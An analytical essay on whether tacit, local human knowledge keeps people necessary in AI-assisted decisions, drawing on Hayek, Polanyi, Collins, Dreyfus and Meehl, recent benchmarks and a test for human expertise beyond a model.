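# Does dispersed, tacit human knowledge keep people necessary in AI decision-making?

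## What is the claim, and what kinds of knowledge does it rest on?

Much of the knowledge needed to make good decisions is scattered among many people, and nobody has written down a good part of it. Economists have argued about such knowledge since the 1940s, mainly over whether a central planner could run an economy. Philosophers and sociologists came to it by studying skill and scientific practice. As organisations hand more decisions to AI, several writers have drawn on both traditions to conclude that human judgment will stay indispensable however capable AI becomes.

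*AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, describes a local business owner asking his bank manager for more time to repay a loan. As he talks, she senses that something is wrong. His posture is different, his speech has an odd rhythm, and he is not behaving as he did at earlier meetings. She takes in these cues as a single impression and could not list them, just as a pianist could not give the angle of each finger while playing.

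The bank's file on this client presumably contains his accounts and repayment history. The manager also remembers how he behaves when business is good, and she knows what running a firm in that town is like and what people there consider normal to ask of a bank. She could quickly put some of this in a memo, such as the fact that he used to talk about his largest customer and has stopped. She could not put other parts into words at all. Banking researchers call such impressions soft information, meaning information that loses meaning away from the person or setting it came from. The case is invented, so it gives no evidence about how often a manager's unease turns out to be right.

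### Hayek on time and place, Polanyi on skill

The economic half of the argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was answering economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But he argued that almost everyone has some advantage over others in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent relies almost entirely on knowing which opportunities are open at the moment.

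Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because a statistician must group items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. The knowledge also goes out of date. He thought economic problems arise only because things change, so a planner would need all the relevant knowledge promptly. His solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and users economise on it without learning why.

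Most of Hayek's examples are things a person could easily say. A shipper can fully state what he knows in one sentence, such as "The ship leaves on Tuesday with an empty hold." But nobody at the centre would think to ask him in time, and he earns his living by knowing it when others do not. The Cosmos Institute essay describes this whole category as knowledge that its holder will often struggle to explain, which fits Hayek's remarks about learning a job better than it fits his shipping example.

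Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, studied knowledge that is hard to explain. His best-known sentence, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the reasoning. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a false theory of how she does it. People recognise a face among thousands, or see that a friend is in a bad mood, but can name the signs only vaguely. Polanyi argues that we rely on many small details to attend to the whole they form, and that we cannot attend to those details while relying on them in this way. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong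 ones when asked.

Polanyi's thesis is about what the knower can tell. He accepted that an outsider who studies a skilled worker's movements can identify some elements of the skill, and that this makes the knowledge less tacit, although he thought such studies were always incomplete. His view therefore allows that something other than the knower could learn the pattern.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a version of that possibility in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 317 million human judgments about 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project merged and which stories readers voted up. Across 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the judgments. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language model applied. The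 third was a model trained directly on the texts and the judgments. Written criteria accounted for 85% or more of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though less on some individual tasks, and for as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. In every field, the trained model picked up some of what the written criteria missed. So the fact that nobody can state something does not mean that no machine can learn it. Spangher and colleagues do not call what the written criteria missed tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out only some competing explanations. Their model also had millions of recorded judgments to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of one manager's hunches about one town.

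### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered different things. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid simply because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the second situation "mismatched saliences". He saw it in the early 1970s among scientists trying to build a new type of laser, who learned much of what they needed only by spending time with people who had already built one. The borrower who does not mention that his bookkeeper has quit, because it never occurs to him that a lender would care, is another example.

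*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle explain it and that engineers can build it into machines.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living in the group. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a feel for what other road users expect. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary depends on what the people who eat bread will accept. Similarly, in a martial art, hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would win the fight but would not count as a right move.

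On Collins's account, only collective tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, and he is tentative even about that. He says that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. Two findings by Spangher and colleagues fit the idea that shared standards are harder to spell out in larger groups. Written criteria tended to miss more of people's preferences when more judges took part (a correlation of 0.46), and community votes were harder to capture in words than the choices of expert editors and juries.

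Later writers draw the boundary in different places. *Hivemind* (2026), a design for AI agents that share what they learn from colleagues' daily work, puts only relational tacit knowledge within the reach of such a system and calls somatic and collective knowledge inherently beyond it. That is plausible for a system that learns from people's exchanges with an AI, but as a general limit on machines it would be stricter than Collins's, since he counts somatic knowledge as explicable. The labour economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, is less sure where the boundary lies. He watched factory workers take over new equipment from the engineers who had installed it. The workers came to understand the machines in their own way, often altered them, and had great trouble saying what they were doing. Piore compares this knowledge to a language, which a community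 shares and keeps changing, and he leaves open whether anyone could codify it.

Collins warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. This applies to most of the examples in this debate. When the bank manager says "I just know", she may be relying on a fact that nobody asked her for, on a trained eye, or on being part of the town, and we can't tell which from her words alone.

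### Four properties that people run together

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence meets the same difficulty. The Wall Street Journal reported this modern version of the claim in July 2026, and the economics blogger DBx (2026) reproduced it with approval. The quoted phrase combines several properties, and the four that matter here can each occur alone.

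| Property | Meaning | A case with this property alone | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | Different people hold different pieces | Penicillin allergies, each noted on the patient's own card | Someone to collect the pieces |
| Unwritten | The holder cannot fully state it | Balancing on a bicycle, which millions of people can do | Examples or practice, since asking is not enough |
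| Fast-changing | It is soon out of date | The pressure in one boiler, shown on a dial | A live reading |
| Social | It holds only because a group keeps to it | The rule about which side of the road to drive on | Contact with the group, in case it changes its ways |

A camera or sensor may solve the problem of speed but not that of social meaning. Good record-keeping brings dispersed knowledge together, but it doesn't capture tacit knowledge such as how a cyclist balances. An argument that shifts from one of these properties of knowledge to another can therefore seem stronger than it is.

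Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) give a recent statement of the claim in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*. They describe a student who uses generative AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The assessment is clear and well organised but wrong, because it overlooks unreliable cold storage, intermittent electricity and low public trust. They call this a failure of contextual judgment. But a nurse at any of the clinics could report the power cuts in one line. That knowledge is dispersed and may change from month to month, but it is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. Public trust is more of a social matter, though a survey would have given some warning of that too. So the failure, as described, seems at least partly due to not asking local people.

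Film ratings are similar. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predicted their own ratings of films better than recommender systems did. A viewer may remember a director's earlier work or have a friend who loved the film, and the platform has this information only if the viewer reports it. The viewer can easily share this knowledge, at least as a predicted rating.

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), on AI agents in social science, argues that an agent can draft a competent research plan but cannot tell whether leading scholars find the topic tired, whether the moment is politically awkward, or whether a particular editor will be sympathetic. This knowledge is social and changes over time, but colleagues also tell each other a good share of it, which makes that share relational in Collins's sense. The paper bases its statement that AI has "none" of this knowledge on examples,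 and does not measure how much an agent would pick up if insiders talked to it.

### The argument in four premises

With the properties separated, the claim looks like this:

1. Good decisions need dispersed, tacit or fleeting knowledge.
2. Nobody can turn that knowledge into data in time for the decision.
3. A machine cannot acquire it for itself, through experience or through relationships with people.
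4. Whoever holds the knowledge must make the decision.

Therefore people remain necessary as deciders.

Writers seldom set the argument out this way. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) observes that Hayek combined a diagnosis about knowledge with a claim about institutions. The first three premises belong to the diagnosis, and the fourth is the claim about institutions. Someone can accept the entire diagnosis and still reject the conclusion.

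The word "need" makes the first premise stronger than it seems, because local knowledge could improve a decision without being essential to it. If a model reads the accounts much better than the manager does, the bank might do better overall with the model, even while losing everything she senses in the meeting. For the premise to support the conclusion, "need" has to mean that decisions made without the knowledge are worse overall than decisions made by people who have it, after counting those people's mistakes.

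*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post by Streetwise Professor, a defender of markets, argues forcefully for the second premise. It says that machines break, workers find better ways to use them, and preferences shift from day to day. Information "flows like a river", while an AI is tied to its training data. The post adds that employees know a great deal that their employers have never managed to extract from them. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making local knowledge codifiable and therefore alienable, meaning that its holder can transfer it to someone else. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, side with the sceptics, partly for a political reason. Collecting everything would take "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and people have historically resisted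 such surveillance. If they are right, "cannot" in the second premise sometimes means "people will not allow it", which could change if people changed their minds.

Even if the second premise holds and no one can hand the knowledge over as data, a newcomer to the bank still learns the town by working there and getting to know people who will tell her things. The third premise has to rule out machines learning the same way. Streetwise Professor's point about training data does not rule this out, because it applies only to a system that stops learning once its training ends. Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge and the thought that people confide only in those they know support the premise better.

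Hayek wavered on the fourth premise. When he introduces local knowledge, he says that others can benefit from it only if the decisions are left to its holder "or are made with his active coöperation". The second option would allow someone at a distance to decide in consultation with the person on the spot. A few pages later, Hayek drops that option and concludes that ultimate decisions must rest with the people who know the circumstances, because he does not expect a central board to gather all the knowledge and issue orders in time. That was a reasonable view of a planning board in 1945, but it depends on how quickly an organisation can communicate and calculate, so it might not hold for another kind of organisation.

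### What a person can do in a decision loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of gathering information, deciding, acting and seeing the result. The bank manager does nearly all of this herself, so it is easy to miss that she fills several roles.

The loan officer may be an informant, who supplies facts for a decision. So may the borrower, or the shopkeeper next door who mentions that the firm has been closing early. The officer is also an observer. An informant can wait for questions, but an observer notices what nobody thought to ask about and judges that it matters. This takes more skill than answering a form, and it helps an organisation when the people who write its forms and the people on the spot notice different things. The officer is the decider if she holds the decision right, which is the authority to grant or refuse the extension. She bears responsibility if her job or reputation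 suffers when the loan goes bad.

A bank could give these roles to different parties. An employee visits the business and writes down an impression, a model decides, and a named officer at head office answers to the regulator. The decision still depends on human knowledge, but no one who knows the client makes it. If the bank lends as well this way as the manager does, people are necessary as informants and observers, which is a good deal weaker than the original claim.

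The common phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, reported on companies that use people to check AI output, and noted that the practice assumes people decide better than AI, which is not always true. A checker may also lack local knowledge and see only the same file as the model.

Some reasons for keeping people don't depend on what they know, so although they may be good reasons, they don't support the argument from dispersed and tacit knowledge. *What will remain for people to do* lists three that could hold even if machines were better at every task. It may be efficient to leave people the work in which their disadvantage is smallest, customers may prefer a human provider, and some tasks may call for a human being's moral judgment. A society might insist on a human judge for that last reason even if it believed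 a machine would find the facts more accurately.

### Useful today, or necessary whatever AI becomes

Sources disagree partly about whether people are necessary permanently or only for now. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us for now* makes the weaker claim in its title and bases it on tacit knowledge. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that a system can never fully escape human judgment, even in principle. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) is harder to place. It says that deciding what AI should do requires knowledge and judgment that people gain through continuous contact with the work, but also that people increasingly do that work alongside AI, which suggests that an AI might have some of the same contact. Piore reads the economist David Autor as holding that machines would never completely substitute for the human capacity for tacit knowledge, and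 calls that conclusion premature, though not necessarily wrong.

Showing that people are useful now takes different evidence from showing that they are necessary. If a loan officer catches something that a model misses, she is useful now. Even a hundred such cases would not show that she is necessary, because the next model might catch what this one missed, or this one might if it were given audio input. Showing necessity requires an argument about the knowledge itself. Of the kinds of knowledge discussed so far, only collective tacit knowledge has such an argument behind it, and Collins limits that argument to what he can foresee.

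The difference matters for how much say people will have in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests reasonably well partly because they depended on human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content. If AI replaces that work, the reason weakens, and votes and consumer choices may lose influence too. Drago and Laine share this worry and call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance".

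That basis for people's influence lasts only as long as the third and fourth premises hold. If tacit knowledge is just hard to collect with present tools, people lose bargaining power as the tools improve, and laws or ownership would have to protect their influence instead. Their influence also depends on their role. A person whom the bank needs only as an informant has some leverage because she can refuse to talk, but she no longer chooses which businesses in the town get more time.

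## Why might tacit knowledge be beyond machines, and has that argument held up?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that machines could not acquire human skill. From the 1960s onwards, he argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly do not. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor named, while an experienced driver does it when it feels right and thinks about the rule only if something goes wrong. Dreyfus called this skilled coping, meaning that the expert responds directly to a situation without first describing it to herself. AI programs of that period applied rules that programmers had written. Dreyfus reasoned that if expertise does not consist of rules, writing more of them will never reproduce it.

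Dreyfus applied this argument to chess, as Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Grandmasters seemed to take in the board as a whole, while a computer could only search through moves and countermoves, which multiply far too fast for any machine to follow to the end of the game. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster. He was wrong, because computers only had to search a little further than they already did and estimate the strength of each position. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he looks, given what anyone knew at the time. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters think, but computers could beat them using a different method.

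The economist David Autor applied a similar argument to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Computers had taken over work such as bookkeeping because programmers could spell out the steps. They had made much less headway with work that takes flexibility, judgment and common sense, because people do that work without knowing the rules they follow, so programmers couldn't write those rules down. Autor's paper is more cautious than Piore makes it sound, since it describes two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgment, or have the machine learn from examples. Autor doubted that learning from examples would go very far soon, partly because a machine might be right on average and still miss the exceptions that matter most.

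### Learning a rule that nobody wrote down

Dreyfus's early argument and Autor's paradox both start from knowledge that people have but cannot state. A machine may still be able to learn that knowledge, depending mostly on whether there are enough examples of people using it.

Driving was one of Polanyi's own examples. He said that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill. He was probably right, but engineers don't need to teach a machine the theory. In the simplest method, imitation learning, they record a car's camera images and a human driver's use of the wheel and pedals. They then train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the driver's action from the camera image. The training software compares each prediction with what the driver did and adjusts the weights slightly to make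 the next prediction closer. After enough repetitions, the network also predicts well on roads that weren't in the recordings. For example, drivers might ease off the accelerator when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may run after it. The network can learn to do the same without anyone writing down the rule or even being aware of it, because images with a ball in them tend to be paired with less pressure on the accelerator.

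The method also picks up misleading patterns. If the recordings show the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the network may learn to brake whenever the light is on. That rule predicts the recordings well but is useless on the road. Developers therefore add practice in simulation, more sensors and some hand-written rules. The Cosmos Institute essay, which is sceptical about AI in general, accepts that self-driving cars now perform very well. It argues that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager has to interpret people.

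That answer does not work for language, which is a highly social skill. Piore, who likens tacit knowledge to a language, points out that native speakers do not learn theirs from formal rules. English speakers say "a lovely little old clock" rather than "an old little lovely clock", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A language model also learns the order from use. In training it receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word or part of a word, and the software adjusts the model's weights when the prediction is poor. Training on a vast amount of text also teaches it how people turn down an invitation without giving offence. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that such models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that causally affect its behaviour. Critics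 who find that definition too broad still have to explain how the models follow norms that nobody spelled out for them.

### The customer-support study

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found signs of the same thing in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). A software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The assistant used a language model from the GPT-3 family, now many generations old. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was one of the company's best.

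The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also reports. Novices and less-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. Fewer agents quit, and customers were in a better mood.

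The researchers also compared the wording of the chats. Less-skilled agents who used the assistant came to write more like skilled ones, which suggests that it had picked up the best agents' habits and was passing them on. Nobody had to ask the best agents to explain what they did. In the version of the study published in 2025, the top agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality, so they seem to have had little to learn from a tool built largely from their own habits.

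The evidence for transfer is indirect, though. Some of what the assistant passed on may have been ordinary facts that any good agent could have put in a manual, such as which setting fixes which error. Spangher and colleagues' comparison of written criteria with a trained model gives more direct evidence. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, surveyed agents about the AI's suggestions. Of those surveyed, 71% agreed that the suggestions helped their work, 77% that they made service faster, and about two thirds that quality improved. These opinions don't show whether the suggestions carried any tacit knowledge.

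### Collins on what language models never hear

Harry Collins accepts much of this. His older work criticised programs whose makers had interviewed experts and turned the answers into rules, losing the social sense of when to bend a rule. In 2024 he wrote that neural networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation, because they absorb language as a society uses it. He had long argued that a person thoroughly immersed in a group's talk can pass for a member, even without doing what its members do. By that standard, language models have made a good start. But he thinks they lack the upbringing in which small children learn a moral code and the difference between truth and lies. Developers try to make up for this afterwards by correcting the model.

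*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the accepted design of their detectors. One recipient called it professionally done, but the physicists still recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations stayed within a small circle, something about the style was wrong, and the time for such attacks on relativity had passed. Collins and Thorne regard such judgments as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up largely by talking to one another in small, closed groups that don't include language models.

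Several of the physicists' reasons don't look very tacit. The physicists gave them when asked, and software could check an author's record or count a journal's self-citations. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, and that a statistical filter would throw out every radical idea along with the cranks, while physicists bear in mind that they might be ignoring an Einstein. This reply is convincing against a simple filter, but less so against a model that has learned from many cases of physicists taking a paper seriously or not, if someone recorded those cases. Collins and Thorne more or less concede this. They can imagine placing a model among the physicists, where it would pick up understanding as Collins did over 45 years, though like him it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They see the potential but call it dangerous, because scientists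 control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from everybody's talk would have no such protection. Collins and Thorne are now arguing about access and safety, and have largely given up the claim that a machine could not have the knowledge.

Collins and Thorne's experiment instead tests how models cope with novelty. In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another and reveals a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. In April 2025 they put the question to 20 language models, and all 20 answered yes. They also obtained ten usable answers from people, and all ten mentioned that a survivor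 might prefer the goat.

The contrast is striking, but the test was small and slightly uneven. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, which made the apocalypse stand out as the change, while the models got the question without that introduction. Collins and Thorne also set aside four of the 14 human replies, two of them for giving no explanation. Presumably none of the remaining ten people had lived through an apocalypse. They knew from books, films and common sense that petrol would run out and that goats give milk, and the models had trained on plenty of text about both. So the models probably failed to use something they had already learned, which is a real weakness but a different one from lacking access to a society's unwritten knowledge.

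### Selected data, fixed categories and personal stakes

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that a gap would remain even if a model learned from recordings of the bank manager at work. Someone has to decide what goes into the recordings, and may include the transcript, some financial figures and whether the client repaid, but not the handshake or the pauses between words. The essay concludes that a system trained on such data inherits that person's judgment, and so can never fully escape human judgment.

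The system does inherit that judgment about what to record, but the person who decided years ago to record client meetings need not take part in today's loan decision. Fuller recording also requires less fine judgment about what to select, since a person who installs a camera chooses where to point it but does not need to know which facial movements suggest dishonesty. The argument still supports a narrower point, that a model cannot learn from information it never receives. If the only warning was in the handshake and nobody recorded it, more computing power will not recover it.

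The essay also argues that a system cannot notice when its own categories have stopped fitting, because those categories determine what it counts as important. In its words, "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights." It offers Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, as an example of someone who did see past the categories. The company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. But Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and in 1979 he launched the Walkman even though the rest of the company objected.

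This is right about a program that maximises a fixed score. A model that predicts missed payments does not check whether a missed payment still means the same thing after a flood has closed the only bridge into town. A language model is less confined, because it can point out that the bank's form has no box for floods if someone has told it about the flood. The Walkman also seems an awkward example, since nearly all the other people at Sony missed the opportunity too. The apocalypse puzzle supports the essay better, because all 20 models kept pursuing the game's usual goal after it had quietly stopped making sense.

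The argument that machines can learn tacit knowledge from examples is harder to apply to rare situations, which provide few examples. The customer-support assistant had many conversations about one company's products to learn from, whereas a manager in a small town may meet a particular kind of fraud once in her career. She also has few examples, and relies on what she knows about people in general. How well a model can do the same is a matter of degree and may vary between models.

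Finally, the essay says that having something to lose makes the manager pay closer attention. A wrong decision may hurt her reputation and her business, and she has to weigh her relationship with the client against her duty to the bank, with no common measure for the two. It seems plausible that a person in this position would ask one more question before signing. But the essay offers no evidence of how much this improves decisions, and fear of blame could also lead her to turn down good borrowers. A machine also doesn't necessarily need to have anything at stake to benefit from what people learned when they did. For example, the customer-support assistant seems to have passed on the habits of workers who could lose their jobs.

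When neural networks came back into fashion, Dreyfus accepted that they avoided the problem of writing rules. But a network also has to generalise from its examples as people would, and he argued that to treat the same things as relevant it would need something like a human body, with human needs and desires. Today's language models are strong evidence against this, since they have no body and generalise sensibly in most everyday conversation, though they do worse at visual tasks.

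### Where models still fail at things people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and at least three out of four people solved each original.

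On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. People had averaged 91% on the original questions. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they estimated how often a model would get a whole family of questions right four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The best five averaged 86%, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Nobody tested people this way, but someone who is right 91% of the time and makes errors at random would get 16 in a row only about one time in five.

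Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Mostly the models misjudged a position or direction in a picture, or miscounted. Longer reasoning did little to help with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. This may fit Polanyi's argument, because people can pick out the overlapping keys on a ring without being able to say how, and a model doesn't gain that ability by talking itself through the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. Weak vision would matter at a bank, where a manager might notice a change in a client's posture, although counting objects in a picture is quite different from reading a person.

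These weaknesses are shrinking quickly. On the vision families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a consistency score of 31%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. Given such fast improvement, these weaknesses seem unlikely to reflect a limit in principle on what machines can do.

The exam also bears on Collins and Thorne's claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch in 2026 and have kept most of them private, so the best models were not relying on earlier discussion of them. Collins and Thorne could fairly answer that these are new questions of familiar kinds. They also describe "overshadowing", in which a model overlooks a change to a famous problem because the original dominates the training text. When asked about a version of Schrödinger's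 cat in which the cat is dead before it goes into the box, GPT-4o gave it a 50% chance of being alive. Kelly and colleagues still find such mistakes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all attempts, but most of the questions were not altered puzzles, so the rate on those that were is presumably higher.

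### Does the argument retreat with each advance?

One reader replied to the Cosmos Institute essay that predictions that AI, though good at one thing, will stay bad at another have aged poorly over the past ten years. The reader has a point, since Dreyfus was wrong about chess and driving no longer looks safe from machines. Collins recalls a contest built on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI companies either stayed away or entered machines that did very badly. Language models now handle such sentences easily, and Collins himself says that recent AI has shifted the focus of his critique.

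It is reasonable for Collins to change his argument when the machines change, and his record is better than the charge implies. In an interview with Richards in *Artifictional intelligence*, he said that human intelligence is essentially collective and that builders of AI were wrong to look for it in the brain. Programs built from experts' stated rules disappointed, and neural networks became successful once they learned from the language of whole societies. Collins and Thorne have some justification for counting this as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge.

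The charge has more force against the way Collins and Thorne explain success. When a model fails a new puzzle, they conclude that it lacks human understanding. When a later model solves it, they conclude that people have discussed the answer in writing or that developers have added it by hand. They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two for these reasons. No success with a published puzzle could therefore count against their view. One of their own cases fits this explanation badly. An early ChatGPT missed the point of a Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors, and a later one got it right, which might be due to discussion online. But Collins then made up a version in which the doors were solid and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled that perfectly too, and Collins and Thorne admit that they find this puzzling. A fairer test would use a steady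 supply of unpublished problems, with both sides committing to predictions beforehand.

They do expect machines to produce new knowledge in fields whose procedures are so settled that research amounts to solving set puzzles. Mathematical proof may be such a field. If so, their view is consistent with the computer-checked progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow that Kelly and colleagues mention among recent advances. However, that progress fits poorly with their remark that models are at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought.

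Their argument about timing has held up best. Some early builders of the laser that Collins studied failed because they stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, as the circuit diagram seemed to suggest. Those who had spent time with a working laser copied its layout and hung the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but the reason wasn't widely understood and written down until later. Any model could learn that today. But Collins and Thorne point out that people who try new things keep producing knowledge of this sort, and that it circulates in workshops and conversations before it reaches any text. A model that learns only from text will always get it late. Whether a model is limited to text depends on the people who build it and those who decide whether to give it access to the workshops and conversations.

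## How can one test whether a person knows something the machine does not?

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such knowledge in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist uses an equation to predict a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would still rely on the equation. Professors break their legs so rarely that a statistician would have no reason to include broken legs in the equation, but this one is enough to overturn the prediction.

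The doctor's fact is dispersed and recent, but it isn't tacit, because one sentence is enough to pass it on. The bank manager who senses that something is wrong with her client can't put what she senses into a sentence. In effect, she believes she has seen a broken leg, and people believe this too often.

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical predictions were at least as accurate in every study. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes one in which a clerk predicted the marks of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers for each student into an equation. Counsellors who had also interviewed the students did no better. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an overview of this research, reports that even experts who see the statistical prediction first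 are less accurate than it is in many areas, apparently because they give their own judgment too much weight. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later wrote that clinicians who may overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

### Cases that look the same to the model

A person can predict worse than a model overall and still have information that it lacks, so comparing their accuracy does not show whether the person knows something extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) proposed a better test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They check whether the human judgment still predicts the outcome among cases that the model cannot tell apart.

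Suppose a model gives 200 loan applicants the same 10% risk of default, and a loan officer who has met them flags 40 as bad risks. The bank lends to all 200 anyway, and 20 default. If four of those 20 are among the 40 she flagged, the flagged applicants defaulted at the same 10% rate as the rest, and her flags added nothing. If ten are among the 40, the flagged applicants defaulted at 25% and the other 160 at only 6.25%, so her flags separated riskier applicants from safer ones in a group the model had scored identically. An officer who flagged 40 people at random would include ten or more of the defaulters about one time in 700, so luck is an unlikely explanation. She seems to have private information, meaning relevant information that the model lacks.

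In symbols, let Y be the outcome, H the human judgment and X the information that the model has. The person adds nothing if Y is independent of H given X:

Y ⊥ H | X, or equivalently P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

This means that for someone who already knows X, learning H does not change the probability of Y. In the example, learning that the officer flagged an applicant raises the probability of default from 10% to 25%, so the equation fails.

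The example simplifies by treating the model's score as the whole of X. If the model made poor use of the applicants' files, the officer might have beaten the score just by reading them better. To show that she knew something that wasn't in the files, a researcher would have to compare applicants whose files match.

Alur and colleagues test this by pairing cases with the same or nearly the same recorded characteristics. A computer then gives each pair a 50% chance of having its two human judgments swapped. If the expert relied only on the recorded characteristics, the judgments should be about as accurate after the swaps as before. The computer repeats the swapping many times, and if the original judgments are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was probably using other information.

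Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital in that time. A simple rule based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure that uses nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin, would arguably have made better decisions than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

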